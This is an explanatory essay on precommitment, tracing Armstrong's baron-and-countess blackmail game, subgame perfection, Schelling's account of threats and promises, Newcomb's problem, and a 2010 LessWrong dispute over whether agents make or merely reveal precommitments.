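# Can an agent make a precommitment, or only reveal one? Decision procedures, signals and counterfactual commitments

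## Threats, strategies and the problem of being believed

An agent precommits when it settles in advance on an act that it may have reason to avoid when the time comes. A dieter precommits when he bets a friend that he will keep to his diet, and a government does so when it vows to answer any attack with a ruinous war. The idea comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. It is also used in decision theory, the study of what it is rational for an agent to do, particularly in puzzles where somebody can foresee the agent's choice.

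Threats make precommitment hard to define, because nobody carries out a threat that works. A threat succeeds entirely through what the other side believes would happen if they defied it, and it is not obvious what, if anything, committing to the threat changes in the person who makes it.

### The baron and the countess

Stuart Armstrong's *The Blackmail Equation* (2010), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, illustrates the difficulty with a small model that he credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and decision theory. A baron and a countess have had an affair. The baron demands hush money and threatens to reveal the affair if she refuses, although exposure would ruin him too. She decides whether to pay, and then he decides whether to talk. The payoffs below show how good each outcome is for each of them, with the baron's listed first.

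| | She pays | She refuses |
|---|---|---|
| He stays silent | 10, −10 | 0, 0 |
| He reveals | −90, −110 | −100, −100 |

Exposure costs each of them 100, and payment moves 10 from her to him.

Game theorists solve a game like this by backward induction. They work out what the last player would do in each position he could face, then what the player before him would do, knowing this. The baron moves last. If the countess has paid, he gets 10 by staying silent and −90 by talking. If she has refused, he gets 0 by staying silent and −100 by talking. Silence is better by 100 in both cases, so his threat to talk is empty. The countess can work this out too. She expects to lose 10 if she pays and nothing if she refuses, so she refuses.

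Now suppose he can bind himself, before she decides, to a rule for responding to her. Armstrong calls such a rule a tactic, and there are four.

| The baron's tactic | If she pays | If she refuses | Her better choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-blackmail | he reveals | he is silent | refuse | 0, 0 |
| Blabbermouth | he reveals | he reveals | refuse | −100, −100 |
| Not-a-word | he is silent | he is silent | refuse | 0, 0 |
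| Blackmail | he is silent | he reveals | pay | 10, −10 |

Only the last tactic gets him any money. If the countess believes he has committed himself to it, refusing costs her 100 and paying costs her 10, so she pays and he never carries out the ruinous threat. Armstrong adds that the baron could just as well threaten to reveal the affair, burn down his palace and kill his dogs, since he will not have to do any of it.

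One reader objected in a comment on the post that Armstrong had assumed away almost all the difficult parts of the problem, since it is extremely hard to commit credibly to something one would clearly rather not do. The reader seems right about where the difficulty lies. Armstrong's stated conditions include that the baron can precommit to a tactic and that the countess finds the precommitment plausible, and the arithmetic is easy once both hold.

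### Strategies and actions

Game theorists use "strategy" as a technical term for what Armstrong calls a tactic. *Extensive Games with Perfect Information* (Osborne 2004), a textbook chapter on games played move by move, defines a player's strategy as a function that assigns an action to every sequence of earlier moves after which it is that player's turn. The baron has two actions, talking and keeping quiet, but four strategies, because each strategy specifies an action for each of the countess's two choices. The countess moves first, so each of her strategies is a single action.

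Unlike an ordinary plan, a strategy under this definition must specify a move even for positions that the player's own earlier moves rule out. In one of Osborne's games, a player can end play at once or let it continue, and if it continues she may get a second turn. A strategy of ending play at once must still specify what she would do on that second turn. Osborne concedes that the word "strategy" fits this badly, and offers two interpretations of the extra requirement. The specified move may be what the player would do if she let play continue by mistake. Or it may be what she believes the other player expects her to do, which she has to consider before she can decide that ending the game is wise. Only the first interpretation describes her conduct, since the second describes her belief about the other player's belief.

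The outcome of a game depends only on the parts of the strategies that come into play. Game theorists call these parts "on the path" and the rest "off the path". When the countess pays and the baron keeps quiet, his readiness to expose her lies off the path. An onlooker would see the same events if the baron's strategy were not-a-word and she had paid him needlessly.

### When a threat is credible

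A threat or promise is credible when others have good reason to expect the person who made it to carry it out. Nash equilibrium, the best-known solution concept in game theory, is a poor test of credibility. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that nobody gains by switching while the others stay as they are. Successful blackmail fits this definition. The countess would only lose by refusing, given the baron's blackmail strategy. He cannot get more than 10, given that she pays, and the part of his strategy that would ruin him doesn't lower his payoff because she never triggers it.

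Osborne shows the problem with equilibria of this kind using a market that a challenger may enter or stay out of. If it enters, the incumbent firm may fight or acquiesce. The challenger gets 2 if it enters unopposed, 1 if it stays out and 0 if there is a fight; the incumbent gets 1, 2 and 0 in the same three cases. "Stay out" paired with "fight any entrant" is a Nash equilibrium, but a challenger that always stays out never observes whether the incumbent would fight. Osborne then supposes that players occasionally make mistakes, so that everyone eventually sees what everyone else does in every position. The challenger can now learn how the incumbent responds to entry, but the equilibrium no longer holds, because the incumbent is better off acquiescing when a challenger does enter.

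The remedy is a stricter test, subgame perfection, which the economist Reinhard Selten proposed in 1965. A subgame is whatever remains of a game after some sequence of moves. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if no player could do better by switching strategy in any subgame, including those the players never reach. In the market, only entry followed by acquiescence passes this test. In the baron's game, three pairs of strategies are Nash equilibria: payment with blackmail, refusal with not-a-word, and refusal with anti-blackmail. Blackmail fails the test after a refusal, and anti-blackmail fails it after a payment, so only refusal with not-a-word is subgame perfect.

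Under subgame perfection, then, a threat is believable only if carrying it out would be in the threatener's interest if the occasion arose. This does not rule out a baron blackmailing a countess, because the model assumes that the player is still free to choose when the time comes, as Osborne points out about the incumbent. An incumbent that could commit itself to fight would keep the challenger out, and would prefer that result.

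For some time game theorists had reduced a game played over time to one simultaneous choice of complete strategies. This hid the assumption, because a player who picks a whole strategy at the start has already committed himself to it. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, argues that the reduction obscured the whole problem of credibility. If a threat is valuable only because it influences the other player, there is no general reason to expect anyone to want to carry it out afterwards. He gives much of the credit for reviving the question to Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which Selten and others cited when they took up the question.

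### Schelling on commitments, threats and promises

For Schelling, an economist who wrote about nuclear deterrence as well as wage bargaining, a commitment is a voluntary and irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice. The paradox he built on is that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." His example is a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 and who would like the seller to believe that he will pay no more than $16,000. Saying so achieves little if the seller knows what the house is worth to him. Schelling's advice is to make it true. The buyer places an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now leave him with a gain of less than $4,000 on the house and a loss of $5,000 on the bet, so he would rather walk away. He shows the seller the bet, and the seller can take $16,000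 or nothing. (The seller does have one way out, which is to find the third party and pay him a modest sum to release the buyer.)

The same device would work for the baron if the penalty were large enough. Suppose he signs a contract to forfeit 50 if he keeps quiet after a refusal. Silence would then leave him at −50 and talking at −100, so the countess would read the contract and still refuse. A penalty above 100 would change his incentives after a refusal, and the threat would pass the test of subgame perfection. The countess would then pay, and he would lose neither the 100 nor the forfeit.

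Schelling distinguishes a plain commitment, such as the buyer's bet, from a threat, such as the baron's. The commitment fixes a course of action, while the threat fixes a reaction to the other party's behavior, one that the threatener would plainly prefer not to carry out if it came to that. If he would want to carry it out anyway, Schelling prefers to call it a warning. A householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, because he has every reason to make the call.

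According to Schelling, a threat can be plausible even when carrying it out would hurt the person who makes it at least as much as the victim. Slantchev (2014) sets out to prove the same point in lecture notes on credible commitments. In Armstrong's example, exposure would hurt the baron and the countess equally, and her choice depends on her own payoffs and on whether she believes him. Schelling adds that a threat cannot be too large unless its size makes it harder to believe. That qualification matters for the burning palace, because the extra horrors give the countess a reason to doubt the threat, although Armstrong is right that they do the baron no harm if she believes in them.

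A promise, in Schelling's usage, is a commitment to the other party in a bargain, and people need one whenever an agreement leaves somebody an incentive to cheat. He observes that the law gives corporations a "right" to be sued, which helps them borrow because nobody would lend to a company that could not be held to its debts. The blackmail tactic contains a promise as well as a threat, since the countess is paying for silence. In Armstrong's game the baron has no incentive to break that promise, because talking after she has paid would leave him 100 worse off. A blackmailer who could come back for more money would have to make the promise credible as well as the threat.

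Schelling imagines a society in which everybody knows that the words "cross my heart" bind absolutely, so anyone can commit himself by saying them. He finds it remarkable that real people and states have no such universal device, only methods that are mostly ambiguous, unsure or occasionally available.

### Predictors and readable programs

Decision theorists often remove this obstacle by imagining an observer who needs no contract or oath. In the standard case, Newcomb's problem, an agent may take either a closed box or both that box and a second one that holds $1,000. A highly reliable predictor, usually called Omega, has forecast the choice beforehand. It put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. Two-boxers argue that the money is already either there or not, so the agent may as well take the extra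 $1,000. One-boxers reply that the agents who leave the $1,000 behind are the ones who get the million.

Armstrong notes that Omega is to the agent roughly what the baron is to the countess, in that each has a conditional rule and is better informed. For the theory of commitment, though, the agent's side of the puzzle is more interesting. Most two-boxers accept that an agent who had committed to one box before the forecast would have got the million, which raises the question of what counts as having committed. According to LessWrong's reference page *Pre-Commitment*, a precommitment earns the million so long as Omega can read it, and binds the agent so long as the agent follows through. The page calls a visible step, such as handing over a deposit, a formal precommitment. An effective precommitment is the fact that the agent will act in a certain way, which a good enough predictor could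 discover even if the agent had taken no step at all.

Armstrong restates his story with agents that are programs, which makes it easier to picture. The baron and the countess exchange source code. His program first checks from her code that she would treat his behaviour as fixed. It then runs her program on each of the four tactics to see how she would respond, and keeps the tactic with the best result for him. Her program runs his to find out which tactic he has settled on, then pays or refuses, whichever is better for her. Each program models the other, but the regress stops because his always gives hers a definite tactic to respond to. Armstrong admits that both programs may run forever against other opponents. The model also assumes that the baron can commit, because his program outputs a whole tactic and has no later step at which he might reconsider after a refusal.

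One practical reason to think about agents in this way, as *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) points out, is that one software system can read another's source code and one company can read another's bylaws. The paper's formal results assume that each institution sees the other's true operating procedures, which may not match a company's bylaws. The theoretical reason is that a program can be a strategy in Osborne's full sense, since it can contain an instruction for responding to a refusal that never comes, and a reader can look that instruction up. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) puts this in terms of commitments: once programs can inspect each other, a player can simply choose a rule such as "cooperate only if I can verify that you will."

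People cannot hand over their source code, and even for programs it is unclear what doing so achieves. Readers of Armstrong's post soon argued about whether the baron could "make" a precommitment. Does committing himself turn him into a different agent from the one who would have kept quiet, or does it only show the countess what he would have done all along? And if she pays, he has no occasion to reveal the affair, so how could anyone learn what he would have done if she had refused?

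## The 2010 dispute over what "making a precommitment" means

The dispute began in the comments on *The Blackmail Equation*, when FAWS asked what would stop the countess from having already precommitted never to respond to blackmail. Another commenter answered that whoever precommits first wins, so a vow she takes after hearing the threat comes too late. Someone then objected that no one precommits "first", because precommitting isn't something an agent does at any particular time. LessWrong's index page on the subject, *Blackmail / Extortion* by Ravid and Raemon, lists 87 comments under the post, and a large share of them grew out of that objection.

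### A fact about the agent, or a decision

The objector, who became FAWS's main critic, argued that an agent's source code, or whatever does the same job in a person, determines what the agent does in every situation. The agent cannot influence the code and can only carry it out. So there is already a fact about what the baron would do if the countess refused, and he cannot change it. As far as the critic could see, when the baron "makes" a precommitment he is only telling the countess his strategy, perhaps after working it out himself.

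The critic then applied this to FAWS's own words. Anyone who says the baron can't precommit to exposing the countess must mean that he has no effective way to signal that he would do it. A baron who can hand over his source code can signal this. He may not even need to hand it over, because in some games the rules leave a rational player only one strategy, and the countess could then work out what he would do just from knowing he is rational.

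FAWS told the critic to stop correcting him about what he thought. He used "precommitting" to mean deciding not to change your mind later, in a way that you will stick to, and said this "has absolutely nothing to do with signaling." He had come to the idea through puzzles about time travel, in which there is no audience to persuade and good acting doesn't help. He argued that signals work on other people's perceptions and so can, at least in principle, deceive, whereas a precommitment in his sense cannot be faked.

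This definition requires the baron both to decide and to follow through if the occasion arises. If he decides but would lose his nerve, he has not precommitted, even if he sincerely believes he has. FAWS accepted the resulting uncertainty. He said he hoped he would carry out one drastic commitment but was not completely sure he could make precommitments that strong.

The critic replied that having taken such a decision is itself a fact about one's strategy, and that this fact looks the same from ten years earlier. He concluded that the difference between a decision somebody has "made" and one he hasn't is superficial. He brought up "counterfactual mugging", a puzzle about whether to hand over money after losing a coin toss one never agreed to, in which nobody takes an explicit decision in advance. FAWS answered that the strategy would not have been his before he took the decision. He thought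 that denying this came close to denying that decisions exist, which he found odd in a discussion of a decision theory thought experiment. As evidence, he said that when he read the puzzle he already considered himself committed to paying, because of some speculations about time travel a couple of years earlier. Without them, he would have said no if someone had demanded an instant answer.

### Rewriting the program and finding out what it does

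Another commenter defended FAWS by rejecting the premise that agents cannot influence their source code. The commenter argued that an agent can edit the text file, recompile it, load the new program and run it, and will do so if its present code treats the edit as a suitable response to its situation. This requires no special kind of freedom. The baron is made of physical parts that other physical processes can rearrange, and after enough rearrangement he is a different agent who behaves differently. The commenter therefore took "You can make precommitments" to be literally true, and took making a precommitment and signalling it to be two separate acts.

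The critic answered that he was interested in the original code. That code already includes whatever instruction leads to the edit, so it is a complete description of the program. The defender was interested in what happened after the edit, because the old program was no longer running.

The commenter who had said that whoever precommits first wins used "precommit" in yet another sense, to mean becoming certain that one's own code will produce a particular act. He agreed with the critic that the original code contains all the information, and he doubted that recompiling was the important part. He noted that a brain has no sharp boundary between program and data, so the baron's code changes in some sense whenever he learns anything. But nobody knows his own code completely, and even someone who did would have to work out what it does in a given case. The baron therefore has to simulate himself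 to some extent before he can be certain. This takes time, so it makes sense to speak of precommitting earlier or later. Signalling comes afterwards, when the countess learns the same fact about him.

This account explains how precommitting can be an event even though it doesn't change the strategy. It also fits a threatener who wants to be honest, because he should know before he announces a threat that he would carry it out. But it has an awkward consequence for the baron if he reasons by backward induction. He simulates himself after a refusal and becomes certain that he would keep quiet. He now has a precommitment in this commenter's sense, but to the wrong act. More self-knowledge won't turn it into a threat, because he can discover the blackmail tactic in himself only if it is already there. If it isn't, he needs the kind of change that FAWS and his defender described.

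The baron's program in Armstrong's post, which tries out each tactic before settling on one, shows why the parties found it so hard to agree. Given this countess, one can say either that it was a blackmailing program from the start and running it only reveals this, or that it acquired a tactic only when its loop finished. Both descriptions fit the same code and predict the same behaviour. The critic said that he and the defender were arguing about relevance, not facts. When the defender conceded that they would probably make the same predictions about how agents would interact, the critic asked how they could then disagree.

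### Ten o'clock and eleven o'clock

Part of the dispute ended in agreement, after some bad temper. The critic had told FAWS that determinism "doesn't allow such magic" and that FAWS should read up on free will. FAWS asked whether the critic was being deliberately obtuse, then gave an example. He considers a strategy that would have him give up his life in certain circumstances. If those circumstances arise before he has committed himself, he backs out, but if they arise afterwards, he goes through with it. By committing himself, he adopts a strategy he had only been considering, and he saw nothing magical in that.

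The critic realized that they had been using "before" differently, and restated the example with clock times. Suppose FAWS decides at 10:30 to follow strategy X. The critic had taken him to mean that until 10:30 there was no fact about which strategy he would be following at 11, and that the decision created that fact. FAWS meant only that he was not following X at 10, decided to follow it at 10:30, and was following it at 11. When asked whether this resolved the disagreement, he said yes, and added that he couldn't see why anybody would have read him the other way.

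The critic thought people commonly confuse the two. Because they can change their minds about what to do at 11, they are tempted to think they can also change the fact of what happens at 11. He recommended treating the procedure you run at 10 and the procedure you run at 11 as separate facts, neither of which ever changes. FAWS had made much the same point using the example of a book. If he moves it from the bookcase to his desk, he changes where the book is, but not where it was going to be two minutes later, because his moving it was part of how it got there.

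The same reasoning applies to the baron. Suppose that at 10 he would keep quiet if the countess refused, that at 10:30 he rewrites his program, and that at 11 he would expose her. He is harmless at 10 and dangerous at 11, and both facts are fixed. The rewriting causes the difference between them but changes neither. So the critic was right that facts about an agent's strategy don't change, but this doesn't support the claim that the agent can't make a precommitment. That claim also assumes that a single procedure covers both hours and is the only one worth asking about. The critic himself noted that the example left the original disagreement open.

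### Formal and effective precommitment

Chris Leong, an editor of LessWrong's page on precommitment, returned to the problem in 2018 and proposed that people were using the word in two senses. A formal precommitment is something like a signed contract or rewritten code. An agent is effectively precommitted to an act if it is logically necessary that the agent will perform it. If the universe is deterministic, every agent is effectively precommitted to everything it will ever do. (Leong set aside quantum mechanics, which would commit agents to probabilities of acting rather than to single acts.) If people have a kind of free will that determinism rules out, nobody is ever effectively precommitted to anything.

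The agent need not know any of this until the moment of choice. To the agent, it seems to have been committed all along, as if by magic, to whatever it picks. A perfect predictor cares only about effective precommitments, and a contract may even mislead it. Ordinary people can't read each other nearly so well, so they ask for contracts. Leong noted that even detectives and poker players, who may be very good at reading people, are nothing like a perfect predictor. He suspected that some of the insistence on formal steps in Newcomb's problem came from imagining Omega as a very shrewd human who might still be outwitted.

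One reader objected that "effective precommitment" was just a long name for commitment, and that in bargaining the appearance of a commitment matters more than the commitment itself. Leong replied that he had often seen people in discussions write as though only formal precommitment counted, perhaps without examining the assumption. He granted that "legible" might have been a better word than "formal".

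That suggestion deserves more attention than it got, because the distinction between formal and effective runs two questions together. One is whether the agent took a step at some point, and the other is whether anybody else can tell what it would do. Either can have a different answer from the other, as in these cases:

| | Others can tell | Others cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent took a step** | The baron signs a contract and shows it to the countess | The baron resolves in private to expose her, or rewrites his program in secret |
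| **The agent took no step** | Anyone can read the baron's program as it was first written | The baron has a vindictive streak that nobody, himself included, has noticed |

Leong's formal precommitment belongs at the top left, although his example of rewriting one's code belongs there only if someone can see the result. His clearest cases of effective precommitment are in the bottom row. FAWS's private decision, at the top right, fits the two labels worst. It is an event, not just a standing fact about him, but it leaves nothing for the countess to inspect. Much of the 2010 thread was about this case. The critic kept moving it into the left-hand column by insisting that FAWS must mean a signal, or into the bottom row by insisting that the decision was only a fact about him.

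LessWrong's page adds that, on the view that an agent is precommitted to whatever it will do, formal precommitment differs only in being easier to predict. This is true in a sense, but a formal precommitment can also change what the agent has reason to do. Suppose a baron who would have kept quiet after a refusal signs a contract to forfeit more than 100 if he does so. The countess will find him easier to predict, but her prediction also changes, because the contract gives him a new reason to talk. A determinist can reply that he was always going to sign, and was therefore always going to be a man who would talk. Even so, the signing is one of the causes of what he would do, and a perfect predictor would have to take it into account. The page itself describes how game theorists often think of commitment, purely in terms of incentives: an agent counts as committed to an act if the penalty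 for departing from it outweighs anything it would gain by doing so. Such a penalty gives the agent a reason to carry out the act, as well as showing others that it will.

Other readers complained that effective precommitment left no room for choice. One wrote that you can't talk about agents making decisions if their decisions are already determined, and that a predictor that is never wrong rules out freedom to choose. Leong agreed that determinism excludes the sort of free will on which several futures are really open, but he denied that deciding requires it. To decide, an agent only has to be able to construct counterfactuals, which means imagining what would follow from each option, and to pick one by comparing them. A chess program does this at every move, and the comparison is useful even if its moves are determined.

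A more technical form of the complaint is harder to answer. Game theorists represent an agent by the points in a game at which it can choose freely. If the baron's move after a refusal is one of those points, they treat both silence and exposure as available to him. Saying that he is also effectively precommitted to exposure treats the same move as already settled, and the reader who raised the point warned that using both descriptions at once risks contradiction. Game theorists usually handle a binding contract by removing the move from the set of free choices, but doing the same for effective precommitment would remove every move anyone ever makes.

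The reply was that newer decision theories extend the usual picture of an agent to cover such cases. The objector did not think this settled much. Anyone can define a new kind of idealised agent and work out what it would do, but showing that this is what people mean by "rational" takes a separate argument. Two people could agree on every empirical and mathematical fact and still recommend different choices in Newcomb's problem.

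The objector seems right that we can't use the notion of effective precommitment to determine what it would be rational to do. If every agent is effectively precommitted to whatever it does, then the two-boxer is as precommitted as the one-boxer. But the notion is still useful for a more modest purpose, which is to name the fact about an agent that a predictor tries to learn. That fact can exist without a contract or a vow.

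### Commitments that nobody knows about

The critic's claim that "can't precommit" means "can't signal it" is nearly true of threats. Suppose the baron binds himself to expose the countess if she refuses, but tells nobody. She expects him to keep quiet, so she refuses. He then has to expose her, and each of them loses 100. Without the commitment, he would have neither gained nor lost anything. FAWS's defender conceded that an agent that makes a precommitment and fails to signal it effectively is out of luck.

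A bluffing baron, on the other hand, gets his 10 as long as the countess believes him. Being committed would help him only by making her more likely to believe the threat, which depends on how closely the signals she receives match the truth. FAWS had said that signalling concerns perceptions and need not involve changing the thing perceived. The critic replied that if signals bore no relation to the truth, listening to them would be like listening to white noise. Both are right. A single bluff can succeed, but a countess would learn nothing from a signal that she knew uncommitted barons could send as easily as committed ones.

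Other commitments are worth having even if nobody else ever hears of them, because they affect the agent's own later conduct. LessWrong's page gives the example of somebody who has an assignment to work on tomorrow and knows he won't feel like it. Deciding now gives him an extra reason to do the work, because he wants to keep his commitments to himself. FAWS thought that people benefit in the same way from resolving in advance not to respond to blackmail, even if they already have a general policy of acting as they would have wished to commit themselves. The critic agreed that specific commitments are useful to people, but thought the concept misleading for perfectly rational agents, because it suggests that a commitment restricts what they can do, when a good enough general strategy would already have taken the situation into account.

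Newcomb's problem shows that an agent can also profit from another party's knowledge without signalling anything. The one-boxer sends Omega no message and may never have thought about boxes until the moment of choice. Omega examines her and fills the box accordingly. She needs Omega to be able to tell what she will do, and a signal is only one way to make that possible. If the word "signal" covered anything from which a predictor can learn, including her brain, signalling would no longer be something she does, and the critic's explanation of what people do when they "make" a precommitment would fail.

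### Whether the original procedure still matters

The disagreement between the critic and FAWS's defender about rewritten code is substantive because it affects what the countess should find out before she answers the baron. The critic argues that the edited code is uninteresting and that the baron must communicate the original. If the countess cannot verify the original, on this view, he cannot signal what he would do after a refusal. The defender argues that the baron could destroy every copy of the original and lose nothing, because the new program is the one that will respond to the countess, and he is telling the truth when he shows it to her.

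If she has to choose after he has rewritten himself, the defender is right. Paying is cheaper for her than exposure, however he came to be that way. The original matters at an earlier stage, when the baron is still deciding whether to rewrite himself and is asking how she treats barons who do. The table gives the results, with the baron's payoff first:

| How the countess treats barons who rewrote themselves | If he rewrites himself | If he leaves himself alone |
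|---|---|---|
| She pays them | 10, −10 | 0, 0 |
| She refuses them | −100, −100 | 0, 0 |

If the countess pays barons who have modified their code, the baron gains 10 by modifying his. If she refuses and he knows it, modifying his code would lose him 100, so he doesn't do it and she loses nothing. The defender himself said that a wise countess will not pay, and that the baron, knowing this, will choose not to modify his code. The original program makes that choice, so her policy can discourage blackmail only by affecting what that program does. The defender's example therefore gives her a reason to care about the original program, even though he said it was no longer running.

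The policy can still hurt her, because some barons may rewrite themselves anyway or may have been stubborn blackmailers from birth. Suppose that a fraction *p* of the barons she could meet would make the threat and carry it out whatever her policy, and the rest would threaten her only if she were known to pay. She loses 10 each time if her policy is to pay and an average of 100*p* if it is to refuse, so refusing is better only if fewer than one baron in ten is stubborn. When she does meet a stubborn baron, she would rather pay, so her refusal is itself the kind of commitment the baron was trying to make.

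FAWS had anticipated the difficulty in the comment that started the thread. His countess would give in only to blackmailers who would have threatened her even if she were absolutely committed to refusing, and not to those who had altered themselves to exploit this exception. Somebody objected that the exception would cover any normal blackmailer. FAWS answered that most normal blackmailers don't bother with victims they know won't give in. His rule avoids pointlessly refusing a baron whom no policy could have deterred. But to apply it, the countess has to know how the baron came to run his program. Reading the program isn't enough, since a baron who was always stubborn and one who made himself stubborn last week may now be running identical code.

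The critic believed that the countess could usually learn something about the baron's original code, because whatever he chooses to show her is evidence about it, though possibly very weak evidence. Even destroying all the copies might not erase the past completely, because physical processes may not allow two different histories to end in exactly the same state. The critic admitted that reconstructing the history could still be infeasible in practice. In that case the countess can't tell the two barons apart and has to treat them alike.

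## Whether an agent has one decision procedure that stays fixed

The critic in the 2010 thread never wrote out in full his argument that people only reveal precommitments. It has three steps:

1. At any time, an agent is running some definite decision procedure.
2. That procedure, together with the inputs the agent goes on to receive, determines every procedure the agent will run later.
3. So a decision adds nothing. It only reveals what the procedure was always going to produce.

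If the argument is sound, a baron who resolves at 10:30 to expose the countess has discovered something about himself and changed nothing.

Some decision theorists assume in their theory of rational choice that an agent runs a particular decision algorithm. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) presents functional decision theory, in which an agent is one instance of such an algorithm, combined with the agent's beliefs and preferences. The same algorithm may also be running elsewhere, for example in a predictor's simulation of the agent. According to the theory, the agent should choose the output that would have the best results if the algorithm produced it wherever it runs. That advice makes sense only if there is a fact about which algorithm the agent is running.

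### Which algorithm is running

The philosopher William MacAskill denies that there is a fact about which algorithm a physical process runs, independent of how somebody chooses to interpret its inputs and outputs. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), he describes an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that is identical, except that it displays a minus sign wherever the first displays none, and none wherever the first displays one. If you enter 2 + 3, the first shows 5 and the second shows −5. If the minus sign means the same abroad as it does here, the foreign calculator works out the sum and reverses its sign, so the two run different algorithms. If people there use the sign to mark positive numbers, the two run the same algorithm and only the notation differs. He thinks that nothing in the machines themselves favours either reading.

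Whether an agent has one fixed decision procedure matters in Newcomb's problem. Functional decision theorists should take one box if we interpret Omega's simulation as running their algorithm, and both boxes if we interpret it as running a different one.

A commenter on MacAskill's post replied that the two calculators are isomorphic, meaning that a simple rule translates the behaviour of one into the behaviour of the other. If your simulation outputs "deux boîtes" where you would say "two boxes", you use the translation that suits the problem and ignore the difference, just as you ignore that the simulation weighs less than you do and uses a different amount of power.

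This answers the calculator example, but MacAskill raised a harder version of the objection. On most accounts of computation, a process runs an algorithm if some mapping connects its physical states to the algorithm's states, and there are a great many possible mappings. Under one of them, part of the US economy might match your algorithm. To ask what would happen if your algorithm gave a different output, you would then have to imagine a different economy, even though the economy has nothing to do with your choice of boxes.

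Abram Demski, who had commented on a draft, agreed that a satisfactory account should not have this consequence and that avoiding it is one of the main difficulties in finding such an account. But he thought he needed a fact about which computation is running for other reasons. For instance, it seemed to him that whether an organism is suffering depends on the computations inside it. This is a good reason to want such a fact, but it won't persuade anyone who doubts that minds are computations.

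The worry is older than functional decision theory. In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam offered a proof that every ordinary physical object, even a rock, runs every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine with a list of states and a rule for which state follows which. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, goes through the proof using a machine that alternates between two states, A and B, and a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because radiation from outside keeps affecting it, so its history divides into seven distinct one-minute stages. If A means being in the first, third, fifth or seventh stage, and B means being in one of the others, then the rock goes through ABABABA, just as the machine would.

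Chalmers answers that Putnam has matched only a trace, the sequence of states on one run. To run a program, an object must also be disposed to make the right transitions from states it never enters, and to make the transitions it did make even if its surroundings had been slightly different. Putnam's proof guarantees neither. The baron's blackmail and not-a-word tactics leave the same trace when the countess pays, so the first step of the argument depends on there being facts about situations that never arise.

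Even this stricter test is easier to pass than it looks. Chalmers shows that any object containing a clock and a dial passes it for every automaton without inputs. The clock ticks reliably through a series of states, and the dial stays in whatever position it starts in. Automata with inputs are harder to match, because the object has to respond correctly to every input it might receive. One machine might print 0 whatever number you enter, while another checks whether the number is prime and then prints 0 either way. But if the first machine also has a dial and a record of its inputs, it counts as running the second machine's automaton. Chalmers finds this very counterintuitive, and avoids it by describing programs in terms of states with many separate parts, each of which must correspond to a separate part of the object. Very few objects could then run a given complex program.

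Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, retreated to the weaker claim that every open system goes through the trace of a running program over a finite period. Chalmers could accept that, since his objection was that a trace isn't enough for implementation. Shagrir argues that the available theories of implementation, including Chalmers's, allow one system to run several different complex automata at once.

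It is therefore doubtful that every agent runs exactly one procedure, but the fixed-fact argument doesn't need that claim. The two machines that print 0 work differently inside but respond identically to every number. In the same way, a baron who tries out all four tactics before settling on blackmail responds to this countess exactly as a baron who had the blackmail tactic from the start. She needs to know how he would respond, and the calculator example gives her no reason to doubt that there is a fact about that. The meaning of a minus sign depends on interpretation, but whether the affair becomes public doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the baron's brain. MacAskill's objection is a bigger problem for functional decision theorists, who need the same algorithm to be running in two places, than for the critic, who can restate his first step in terms of strategies.

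### Learning, rewriting and chance

People learn things and change their minds, so if "procedure" means whatever an agent is running at the moment, it plainly doesn't stay fixed. The second step of the argument allows for this. Call the baron's procedure in the morning P₀ and the things that happen to him during the day i₁, i₂ and so on. Each of them leaves him with a new procedure:

P₁ = U(P₀, i₁), P₂ = U(P₁, i₂), …

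U is the rule that produces his next procedure from his present one and the latest input. Reading a book about bargaining changes his procedure in this way, and so does rewriting his own program. If U is deterministic, every later procedure is a function of his initial procedure, P₀, and the inputs. That function stays fixed, but it is more like an enormous table than a character trait, with one entry for the baron who reads the book and another for the baron whose friend talks him out of the idea.

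The original procedure therefore determines much less than the critic's language suggested. Two barons who were identical at breakfast may differ by eleven o'clock because one received a letter. To predict a baron from his breakfast program, a countess would also need to know everything he had seen since, and some of that depends on what he did, such as which book he took off the shelf. Chalmers makes a related point about people in general. Even if a fatalist were right that each life follows a single path of states, that path would not fully describe the person, because it leaves out how they would have behaved if things had gone differently.

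Chance weakens the second step further. Suppose that, because of some random event in his brain, the baron has at ten o'clock a 30% chance of resolving at 10:30 to expose the countess if she refuses. If he resolves, there is a 90% chance that he would really do it. If he doesn't, there is still a 5% chance that he would do it out of spite. At ten, then, the chance that he would expose her after a refusal is

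0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.305.

By eleven the probability is either 0.9 or 0.05. Given her payoffs, she does better to pay whenever it is above 0.1. If she knows only what the baron was like at ten, she would lose 30.5 on average by refusing, so she pays. If she also knows how his deliberation turned out, she pays only if he resolved.

Part of the critic's argument still holds. At ten o'clock, it is already a fixed fact that the baron has a 30.5% chance of carrying out the threat. But nobody could have learned what kind of baron he would be at eleven by examining him at ten, however thoroughly, so when he resolves, he isn't revealing something that was already there to be found.

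This doesn't fully support FAWS's claim that people really do make precommitments. If a random event determined whether the baron resolved, it seems odd to credit him with the resolution. Chance breaks the link between the original procedure and the later one, but it doesn't replace that link with his own decision. A better way to find out whether his decision has any effect is to assume determinism and examine the third step directly.

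### Why a fixed outcome does not make deciding idle

Ancient philosophers knew a very similar argument as the "idle argument", which Cicero reports in *On Fate*. If you are fated to recover from your illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, and if you are fated not to recover, you won't, whether or not you call one. One or the other is fated, so there is no point in calling a doctor. The baron could likewise reason that it is already settled whether he would expose the countess or keep quiet, so there is no point in resolving to do anything.

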